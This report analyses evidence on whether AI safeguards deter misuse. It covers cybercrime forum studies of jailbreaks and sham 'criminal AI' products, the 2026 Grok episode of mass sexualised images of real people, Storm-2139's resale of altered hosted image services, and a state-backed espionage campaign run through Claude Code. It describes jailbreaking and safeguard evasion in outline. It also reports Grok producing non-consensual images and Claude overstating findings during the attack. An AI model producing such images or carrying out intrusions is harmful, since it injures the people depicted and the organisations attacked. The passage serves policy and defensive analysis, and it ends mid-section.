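Posts on cybercrime forums show how safeguards affect at least some of the people they are meant to stop. Forum members choose their own tools and take their own risks, whereas volunteers in the uplift trials worked on tasks that researchers had set and had nothing at stake if they lost an account. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most extensive study of such posts so far. Collier and Thomas also worked on the studies of booter takedowns.

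The title refers to two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", a phrase from a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents let one person do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", named after vibe coding (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it), AI helps people with bits of programming, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Hughes and colleagues found traces of both, but most of what they found was more mundane.

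### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 10, 2025. That left 97,895 threads, too many to read closely.

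They therefore drew three samples. The first contained 300 threads picked at random across forums and dates, and the second contained 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had found in the data. For the third, they used a language model to label every thread by what it said about AI-assisted coding, and took all 2,603 that were labelled relevant. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions to understand the forums better.

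The labelling largely failed. The model had to give each thread one of five labels, with these results:

| Label | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 95,292 | 97.3% |
| Using AI to code | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| Talking about AI coding in general | 432 | 0.4% |
| AI changed how the person works | 244 | 0.2% |
| AI helped the person overcome a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |

The bottom row is weak evidence in a debate about refusals, because when the researchers read the threads, they found that the model had chosen the wrong specific label almost every time. It was better at telling whether a thread concerned AI coding at all, and roughly 80% of the threads it picked out did. Even so, Hughes and colleagues concluded that those threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. They were longer and more technical than most, and some of the most common uses of AI didn't appear in them. Counting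 mentions of AI on criminal forums without also reading a random sample could mislead in the same way.

### Beginners and ready-made scripts

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots were turning beginners into competent criminals, which we would expect some beginners to mention if it were happening. Newcomers mostly relied on scripts that other people had written. Sellers charge for these scripts while they work well and often give them away once they don't. A script that others have used needs less testing than code a model has just produced. Forum members also pointed out that someone who can't program won't know which part of the code has broken or what to ask the model to change.

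When members did post AI-assisted attempts at malicious tools, more experienced users often mocked them. One joked that if criminals worked this way, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw, or to make malicious programs much better or harder to detect.

Another reason chatbots haven't replaced the forums is that people go there for company as well as instruction. Members complained about others who posted chatbot text, and one objected that "Forums are inherently human". Hughes and colleagues think that even the craze for criminal chatbots was partly social, much like buying a trivial hacking tool to feel part of the scene. If so, asking for access to one is weak evidence that a person intends to commit a crime, just as collecting carding tutorials was.

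### Ordinary code that no refusal covers

Members who could already program were happier with AI. They used chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages or copying from cheat sheets. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for fetching emails from a server and listing their subjects. None did quite what he wanted, but ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these stories were about day jobs and hobbies. When they were about crime, AI usually helped with general programming, because illegal businesses also need websites and customer records.

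This firmly limits what refusals can do, because a model could withhold such code only by withholding it from honest programmers too. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem with phishing emails. Account monitoring doesn't help much either, unless the user reveals what the program is for. For this kind of work, a safeguarded model helps almost as much as an unrestricted one.

It is harder to say how much AI helped. Members reported saving time, but they also had to check and correct the code, and some worried that they were losing their skills. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. Coding models have improved enormously since then, so that figure is out of date, but self-reported time savings still call for caution.

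### WormGPT and the trade in criminal AI

In 2023, sellers began to offer chatbots supposedly made for crime. The best known was WormGPT, first sold on HackForums. Krebs on Security (2023) interviewed its main developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said that about 200 people had paid for it. Licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros. He said it ran on GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download, and that it was no different from other uncensored AIs, or even from a jailbroken ChatGPT, except for the size of its dataset.

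He then started adding refusals of his own. By August 2023 he said that WormGPT blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and its sales channel carried the message "We are uncensored, not blackhat [criminal]!" On the forums, he still told customers that WormGPT would write malware that antivirus programs couldn't detect.

In *Malla* (short for malicious applications of large language models), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied the trade as it stood in 2023. They searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 free ones on Poe and FlowGPT, legitimate sites where people can publish customised chatbots. They identified only eight underlying models behind these 212 services, six of them hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most sellers had simply added a jailbreak to an existing model and sold access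 to it.

Some of the products did work. Lin and colleagues used a few of them to produce code that ran and evaded malware scanners, and phishing emails that passed a spam filter. But a buyer could presumably have got similar results from the underlying model, as WormGPT's developer more or less admitted, and risked receiving nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service and never got access to any of them. They also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, that were made to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. The developer had claimed 200 customers by early August, so either many of them paid some other way or he was exaggerating.

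Of the nine services that the researchers managed to test, five had stopped working by March 2024. Two closed because the sites that hosted them shut down, and three ended in January, when OpenAI retired the old models they used. OpenAI closed those three without trying to, which shows how completely such a service depends on its provider. But providers and hosting sites have to use their power to shut services down. Months after Lin and colleagues reported the free chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT, 150 of the 198 were still available.

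By 2025 forum members had largely stopped believing the advertisements. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) read 163 threads from January to July 2025 and found 27 criminal AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many of them as scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots.

In December 2026, Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported on the leaked source code of a service sold as "hacker AI". Russian security researchers examined the code and found an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act like an AI without limits. The service drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity, and its advertised features for scanning networks and generating viruses didn't exist. About 200 of its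 more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

Some people paid for worse chatbots, which suggests they thought the better ones' refusals stood in their way. Scams are a further obstacle, because a would-be criminal who can't get help from a mainstream model also risks losing money on a substitute. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could increase that risk by flooding the forums with bogus products.

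### Jailbreaks that last a week

Talk of criminal AI declined after early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. According to Hughes and colleagues, this worked quite well at first. From late 2024 members grew frustrated, because working jailbreaks became harder to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Many began to share jailbreaks for models that run offline, where jailbreaks keep working. But the offline models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results.

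Dupont and colleagues found the same trade-off in different data. Forum members liked open-weight models for their looser restrictions and their privacy, but some warned that a model on a home computer would never be good enough for serious work. Members also considered Claude hard to jailbreak and the Chinese model DeepSeek easy, although these were opinions, not test results.

The short life of a jailbreak is a bigger problem for someone selling a service that depends on it than for someone with a single question. Suppose a jailbreak lasts five days and the next one takes five days to find. The person with one question waits five days at most, while the seller has nothing to sell half the time and must keep looking for the next jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues interpret their evidence in this way. They accept that safeguards can't deter a motivated attacker, but think safeguards make misuse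 of hosted models difficult enough to keep it from growing into a large and stable business. They compare this with the effect of repeated booter takedowns.

Fear of being watched also makes it harder for forum members to use AI. Dupont and colleagues found that experienced members broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. These members advised others to remove every identifying detail from their questions, even folder names. This takes effort, and a model given less information about a problem will often give a less useful answer.

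People can avoid some of the risk by using somebody else's account. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, one seller wanted $80 for an account with a subscription that normally cost $250 a month. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a security company's review of forum posts from 2026, describes a similar trade in resold access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A stolen account gets round a ban and puts another person's name on the requests, but the model still refuses what it refused before.

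These posts are good evidence that safeguards make offenders spend time and money, but weaker evidence of how much crime the safeguards prevented. Nobody knows how many people gave up, and someone who tires of looking for jailbreaks can go back to a ready-made script and commit the same crime.

### Spam, romance fraud and other thin-margin schemes

AI made the most difference to schemes that had relied on automation long before chatbots. These include websites filled with text to earn advertising money, networks of fake social media accounts, and romance scams. Each page or victim brings in little, so cheaper text and pictures can make an unprofitable scheme profitable, though it often earns only a few hundred dollars a week. AI also makes automated accounts look less alike, so spam filters have more trouble recognising them.

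Dupont and colleagues likewise found that AI looked more promising for fraud than for writing malware. Forum members discussed using it to rehearse deceptions, feed arguments to scam callers during a conversation, and make the calls with synthetic voices. The researchers also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that AI makes online scams bigger and more profitable.

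AI has also hurt some of these businesses. Members complained that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from their websites, and that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of scammers. Competition is also fierce. When others were excited about a money-making AI-generated "influencer", one member bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail.

Refusals can do little about most of this, since a blog post or an affectionate message is harmless in itself. Fake sexual images of real people, which sellers on the forums also offered, are an exception because a model can detect the harm in the picture. So AI helped forum members most with tasks that a model has no obvious reason to refuse. Collier's university, the University of Edinburgh, summarised the study under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which is too sweeping even for the years before 2026.

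### Claude reaches the forums

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of them came from the additional seven months, compared with 98,000 from the previous three years. Forum members may have been talking about AI far more, or the collection may have covered more material.

The main change was that from January members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. They used it overwhelmingly to write ordinary software that their illegal businesses needed. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a project with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some members tried AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. Jailbreaks were still a major topic,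 and the methods had become more elaborate, presumably because the AI companies had blocked the simpler ones. Scammers also sold fake access to Claude.

This update is less reliable than the main study. The researchers analysed 575 threads for it, 548 of them selected using a language model's labels, and they had already found that such a sample exaggerates how much of the discussion is about coding. The sample therefore can't show how common coding was among all the ways members used AI. The growing use of Claude is probably real, since the number of threads that mention it also rose quickly in early 2026.

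Sophos saw an increase from January in advertisements seeking specialists who could put AI to work for other criminals, which suggests that using AI well had become a skill many criminals lacked. It also collected advertisements for "AI-enabled" malware and tools, but hadn't checked whether they worked as the sellers claimed. In *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, Palmer (2026) highlighted Sophos's finding that people who write malicious code for a living fear losing work to AI.

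Researchers at the security company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI crime tools in December and 1,486 in February across forums, markets and Telegram channels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. This increase is hard to reconcile with slow, piecemeal adoption, but post counts measure advertising more than use, and one seller can post the same offer many times. The offers themselves fit the Cambridge findings better than the total does, because most were for jailbroken or stolen access to mainstream services, with ChatGPT accounts from ten cents.

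Newer products may be better than WormGPT was. In September, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Sophos had found a subscription service that could produce malware. Its selling point was that customers wouldn't need jailbreaks, which would have little appeal if jailbreaks had become easy. A month later, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an automated hacking tool, also sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen access to AI models. Both reports came out after the period that Hughes and colleagues studied.

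### What silence on a forum can show

Much of the case that AI has changed little rests on what forum members didn't write. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made beginners effective, someone would have started selling AI-based tools and lessons, as happened with earlier techniques. In their data, members did swap AI methods for spam and romance fraud, even though sharing a method brings in competitors. The lack of similar exchanges about malware is therefore more informative than it would be if members kept all profitable methods to themselves.

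This evidence isn't conclusive, because anyone can join the forums in the study, and serious criminals may prefer closed groups. But Dupont and colleagues took nearly half of their threads from XSS and Exploit, two forums that are harder to get into, and found that members there had similar doubts about AI. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminals were still at a stage of experimental curiosity in early 2025. Even on those two forums, members may keep their best methods private, and some posters are undercover security analysts. Sophos warns that some criminals may be trying AI quietly without joining the discussion. State-linked groups, which AI companies have caught using their models, have no need to discuss their methods on a forum.

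The amount of discussion is also an ambiguous measure. Talk about criminal chatbots fell over time, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to disappointment. Talk about AI-written articles for spam websites fell too, but they suggest this was because the technique was succeeding and members no longer needed advice. Both explanations fit the posts they read, but the count would fall in either case.

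The date of the data matters most for the finding about friction. Jailbreaks that soon stopped working were a serious nuisance because the models people could run offline were much worse. The data end in July 2026, before the strongest open-weight models appeared. Once a downloadable model is good enough for the job, a criminal who can run it or rent access to it has no reason to search for jailbreaks.

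### If the scripts are already good enough

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has added little to the technical side of cybercrime and that safeguards on AI are working. These conclusions are in some tension. If AI added little because ready-made scripts already worked about as well as an unrestricted model would, refusals had little left to prevent. But if refusals held AI back, an unrestricted model would have helped much more, and the refusals may have prevented a good deal.

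The posts can't settle this because they mostly show what people achieved with safeguards in place, as do the uplift trials that left refusals switched on. Some forum members did have unrestricted models, either WormGPT and its successors or models on their own computers, and they got little out of them. This favours the explanation that scripts were enough, but only for weak models. GPT-J, which WormGPT was reportedly built on, wrote poor code even by the standards of 2023.

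Whether safeguards still matter probably depends on the task. A beginner needs only the script to run a well-known attack, so a model's refusal makes no difference. Refusals probably matter more once the script stops working. Forum members often give scripts away because defenders have learned to counter them, so a free one may fail. The beginner could ask a capable unrestricted model to fix it, but with a safeguarded model they would need a working jailbreak, or would have to pay for a newer script or wait for someone to give one away.

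## Abusive images: guides, paid services and the Grok episode of 2026

A model can detect the harm in its own output when it makes fake sexual images of real people, unlike when it writes phishing emails. Sceptics can argue that this hardly matters, because anyone can download an image model without refusals, follow a guide, or pay an "undressing" website a few cents. All these alternatives were available in the last days of 2025, when Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, began making sexualised pictures of real people for almost anyone who asked. X restricted it about two weeks later. Because the alternatives stayed available while one provider's safeguards failed and then partly returned, the episode is the closest thing there is to a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can learn from.

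### What people could already get

By the end of 2024, people had shared tens of thousands of downloadable models that each depicted a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of about 2,000 such models they examined more closely, from Civitai and one other site, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Scores of tutorials explained how to make such models.

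These figures measure supply better than harm. One download can lead to thousands of images or none, and not all the models were for sexual use. Creators had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", though they had reason to avoid such tags because the site banned sexual images of real people. The models came from only 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975.

Civitai has since banned content depicting real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the services behind such images, cites a May 2025 news report that called the ban a major blow to the trade. But many of the files survived. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that nearly all the sexual models shared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, were in a single archive. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once, yet anyone could still download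 them.

A host can do more before a model spreads. Civitai had long banned realistic models of children and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no realistic models of children on the site. People still made such material elsewhere. Cui and colleagues cite a news report that AI-made child abuse material found online surged in 2025. The report was based on the work of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such material taken down. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which abuse communities retrained models themselves, partly to get round restrictions.

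The 4chan study also shows how many people the free tools and guides had not reached. In 41 days from late January 2026, the researchers found 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, mostly made with open-weight models, and 16,876 requests for such images. Three-quarters of the requests concerned people who weren't celebrities, and only 22.6% got a result. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers matched requests to results by comparing faces and would have missed unclear ones.

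People therefore asked strangers for images thousands of times, usually without success, even though the models were free and paid sites charged as little as six cents an image. The study doesn't establish why. Some requesters may have lacked a good enough computer or not wanted to give such a site their payment details, and some may have gone elsewhere afterwards. Complete written guides were also scarcer than one might expect. The researchers found links to only two in 3,661 threads, although 17 of the 61 most active named producers gave technical advice.

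### The surge and X's response

Grok's weakness was known months earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists a news report from May 2025 that Grok would publicly undress women in images on X. TechSpot noted that Grok's developer, xAI, added a "Spicy" mode for adult material in August. In December, xAI began letting users edit photographs through Grok.

On December 31 Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to Grok soared. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3 a post on that account had mentioned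 "lapses in safeguards". But a chatbot's post isn't necessarily a statement by its developer, and the images continued to appear.

X then limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users on January 8. They could still undress people in images, as Futurism pointed out, and Grok's website still did so for free. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including paying users. That rule didn't cover Grok's app or website.

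### Counting the images

Published estimates of the share of images that were sexualised during the surge range from 41% to 85%, partly because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to pick out images of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million, a deliberately cautious figure that leaves out men.

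The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period starting on December 29. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and from that estimated a total of about three million. Its definition included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting errors in judging age.

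Independent researcher Genevieve Oh calculated the 85% figure, according to TechSpot. The detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator, far below the average of 190 sexualised images a minute implied by CCDH's total. Copyleaks counted only the images it happened to observe and called its figure conservative.

Neither of the two large estimates counts non-consensual images separately. As reported, their definitions would include an image of a woman in a swimsuit that she had asked Grok to make from her own photograph. Such requests were probably uncommon. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, found that when people mentioned Grok in a reply on X, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, because those mentions included ordinary questions as well as image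 requests.

The best data from after the restrictions come from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). They collected two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as abusive, and a person checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. Leaving out 57 in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

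| Source | Period | Images or conversations examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 11 days from Dec 29 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 to Mar 27 | 50,041 | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok carried out | 2.9% to 3.1% |

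### Missing refusals, convenience and publicity

Open-weight models had lacked effective refusals for years without causing anything as visible as the Grok episode. Fontana and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps. Previously, someone had to find a tool and a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere. On X the photograph was usually there already, and a one-sentence request was enough for Grok to make the picture and post it publicly as a reply.

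Each of those public requests also served as a guide. Anyone who saw one could copy its wording, and the picture underneath showed that it had worked. Because these requests depended on a hosted model, X could stop them from working for everyone at once.

Publicity also mattered a great deal. The number of images rose fourteenfold after Musk's post, with no sign that Grok's refusals changed that day. Bouchaud's sample, which begins on Christmas Day, suggests that refusals were already missing, although many of its images may date from the sample's last two days, when the surge had begun. But Grok was probably a large source even before the surge. If only a tenth of the images from the preceding nine days were sexualised, Grok was making about 3,500 a day. The 4chan users whom Cui and colleagues studied later posted about 590 a day.

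We can't attribute a set percentage of the surge to missing refusals, because the causes multiply. Convenience and publicity determine how many people ask for an image, and refusals determine how many of them get one. With strict refusals, Grok would have turned away most of the users who came because of Musk's post. Without the built-in editing and posting, Grok would have been one more source of images that people could already get elsewhere, even with refusals missing. Other mainstream AI services are also easy to use, yet Cui and colleagues saw only a small number of cases in which 4chan users had got round these services' restrictions to make such images, as we would expect if refusals push this kind of misuse towards less convenient tools.

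In the formula for harm prevented, the episode raised *n*, the number of people who tried, while the gap between *U* and *S* was still wide. A determined abuser could already succeed without Grok. Most of those who joined in after New Year had presumably never installed an image model or paid an undressing site, and many would never have bothered. Hughes and colleagues similarly distinguish harm that takes skilled adaptation of a model from harm that is possible with the model "out of the box".

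The difference is easy to exaggerate, for two reasons. Nobody knows how many images people make privately on paid sites, so some of the surge may have come from people who had previously used those sites. The images also differed in kind. The New York Times compared Grok's output with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the newspaper's cautious estimate, Grok produced more images than that about every five hours. But the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes, while many of Grok's pictures showed someone in a bikini. A bikini picture can still humiliate the person in it, especially when it appears in public under her own post, but counting the two kinds as equal would be misleading.

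### What changed after January

The paywall of January 8 was nearly a test of friction alone, since it made the images more expensive without making Grok refuse to produce them. According to Conger and colleagues, it significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give a figure, and interest may already have been fading. A subscription is a small obstacle, but paying also ties the request to a card, which may deter people as much as the price does. Critics fairly objected that X was now charging for abuse. According to an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, the paywall earned money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

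After the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made somewhat less revealing pictures. The Delft data begin five weeks later and show that the safeguards still failed some of the time. Fontana and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether abuse had become more or less common, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. That rules out an exact comparison, but their count included pictures in bikinis and costumes as well as nudity, so differences in definition are unlikely to explain a drop from at least 41% to 3%.

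The number of abusive images probably fell even more than their share did. If Grok had returned to its pre-surge output of about 35,000 images a day, 3% would mean around 1,000 abusive images daily, compared with some 200,000 in early January. The volume in spring is unknown, and these figures exclude people who moved to Grok's app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people after January 14. Indicator described Telegram users trading tips for getting images out of Grok, and the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children.

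The study also leaves out every request that Grok turned down, because it included only conversations that produced an image. We therefore can't calculate how often the new safeguards worked.

The remaining abuse came from a mix of casual and persistent users, much like booter customers. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, most of whom appeared only once, but nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine accounts could have prevented about 300 of the cases in the sample, unless their owners had opened new ones. X had said in January that it would permanently suspend people who used Grok to make illegal content, but these nine accounts suggest that it didn't do so consistently.

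Abuse was hard to recognise because many of the requests were harmless as text and became abusive only in combination with the photograph. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation and the finished picture. The model has access to both, whereas the attacker in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example never shows it the malicious link. But the model can't tell whether the person in the photograph has consented. X's rule against revealing pictures of any real person makes that unnecessary, though it also blocks some people who want to edit photographs of themselves. Such requests seem to be uncommon, since only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases appeared to be self-portraits.

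### Storm-2139

Microsoft had faced a more organised version of the problem a year earlier. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to access hosted AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group altered what the services would do, then resold access with detailed instructions for making forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Some members built the tools, others supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and the customers made the images. CyberScoop reported that the scheme produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules.

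This combined a guide, a tool and a paid service, and all of it depended on computers that Microsoft ran. Microsoft could therefore cut off the stolen access and strengthen its safeguards, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use* reported. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. Two months later Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer members to the police.

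The lawsuit also set members against one another. They speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users. Some members published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft presents this as proof of a powerful deterrent, but it has an interest in saying so, and it doesn't report how many customers gave up. Determined customers could still use an open-weight model to make such pictures.

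Free image models without refusals had been available for two years, yet people paid for stolen access to hosted ones. Perhaps the hosted models made better pictures, or the customers couldn't run a model themselves. Either way, the free models weren't full substitutes, and Microsoft's safeguards were effective enough that criminals could make a business of defeating them. Bans are also less precise when accounts are stolen, because they cut off the innocent customer.

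### A dollar a picture

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking how well safeguards work by watching what people charge to get round them. Their example is an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023, in which a forum member offered nude pictures of any woman, made with an AI model that he and three partners had created.

| Pictures | Price | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1.00 |
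| 10 | $8 | $0.80 |
| 50 | $40 | $0.80 |
| 90 | $75 | $0.83 |

The reasoning is that nobody would pay a dollar for something an ordinary chatbot did for free, so a price above zero is evidence of an obstacle, and a rising price might show that the obstacle is growing. By this measure, Grok's price on X was zero until January 8 and the cost of a subscription for the following week. The idea is attractive because sellers publish their prices, but nobody publishes a count of the people who gave up.

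But besides safeguards, a price depends on computing costs, the seller's time, his risk of prosecution and competition from other sellers. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the price can fall while safeguards on hosted models improve. If the seller runs an open-weight model, as most of 4chan's producers seem to, a hosted model's refusals affect his price only when the users it refuses go to him instead. Stricter refusals might then raise the price by increasing demand, or lower it by attracting more sellers.

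The prices available so far are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that safeguards have lost much of their value. The six cents that Cui and colleagues mention is about a seventeenth of the 2023 price, but it was the lowest price among automated websites, while the 2023 price of a dollar was what one man asked on one forum. He probably hadn't calculated his costs closely, since his largest package cost more per picture than the next largest.

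Price is also only part of what makes these images hard to get. Many of 4chan's producers charge nothing, but requesters there have to wait, and more than three-quarters of requests apparently went unanswered. Some producers even demand the target's name and her relationship to the requester.

The measure would be more useful for comparing the same service before and after a change with a known date. If undressing sites had raised their prices or gained customers just after January 14, it would suggest that Grok's restrictions had sent people back to them. Hughes and colleagues propose the idea but give only one price list, so the comparison remains to be done.

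### Laws against images, services and platforms

Governments had been trying to limit undressing tools since the first app appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. By 2023, 48 American states had laws on intimate images shared without consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 19, 2025 was the first federal law on the subject to cover AI-made images. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them promptly when someone reports them.

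Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the law had an early effect. The House of Representatives passed it on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed within about a week, after a service provider cut it off. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and followed activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other kinds of pornography on the same site whose activity had tracked that of the fake images beforehand.

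Posts and requests for fake images rose above that prediction on all three sites. The researchers conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking, which is plausible, but the design can't separate displacement from the spread of better image tools, which would have increased AI-made posts without affecting other pornography. On one site the rise had begun before the House voted. The law had also had little time to work, because it gave platforms a year to set up their removal process, and the researchers saw no sign of removals. The study is good evidence that the passage of a law and the loss of one famous site didn't deter people, but it doesn't show what enforcement would do.

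Whether platforms comply matters a great deal to victims. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported images to X under its policy on non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. X quickly removed the images they reported as copyright violations.

British law puts more of the duty on platforms. The Online Safety Act requires them to assess and reduce their users' exposure to illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and one of the other two forums in the Princeton study. Critics objected that the Act banned sharing fake sexual images but not making them. The government then announced that it would make creating them a crime too, and Cui and colleagues report that relevant British legislation had taken effect by June 2026.

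The pressure on X came faster. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by the time the New York Times published its estimates, and TechSpot also listed France, Australia and Brazil. The European Commission opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X tightened Grok's rules within two weeks of the surge, before any of these cases had ended. The threat of fines or a ban probably helped prompt the change, though the outcry alone might have been enough.

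The Digital Services Act should also help outsiders check whether restrictions work, because it lets researchers request public data. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025, and X refused. They then collected the conversations using their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh also complains that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

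A regulator can do all this because X runs Grok and has a business to lose. When a model runs on a private computer, authorities can punish the person who makes or shares the picture and pursue the sites that distribute models or sell finished images, but they can't order anyone to switch the model off.

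## Hosted AI agents that run ordinary hacking tools

Break-ins by AI agents are harder for a provider to recognise than abusive images, because the harm is visible in the image itself. An agent carries out a break-in in thousands of small steps, most of which a security tester hired by the target would also take. The programs involved are often free to download, so withholding them would achieve little. Since 2025, attackers have used hosted agents to run such programs against real organisations. In the cases that AI companies have published, attackers mostly used the model for labour.

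### Espionage with free tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

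Nearly all the tools were standard open-source programs of the kind security testers use. The group wrote its own software to connect them to Claude. This software divided each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results, so the group could attack several targets at once and resume an attack days later.

People chose the targets and made a few later decisions, such as when to move from examining a network to attacking it and which data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied roughly 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. Working time is a poor measure of how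 much they mattered, because someone can choose a target in minutes and everything else depends on that choice.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved a great deal since.

### Criminals and activists with few helpers

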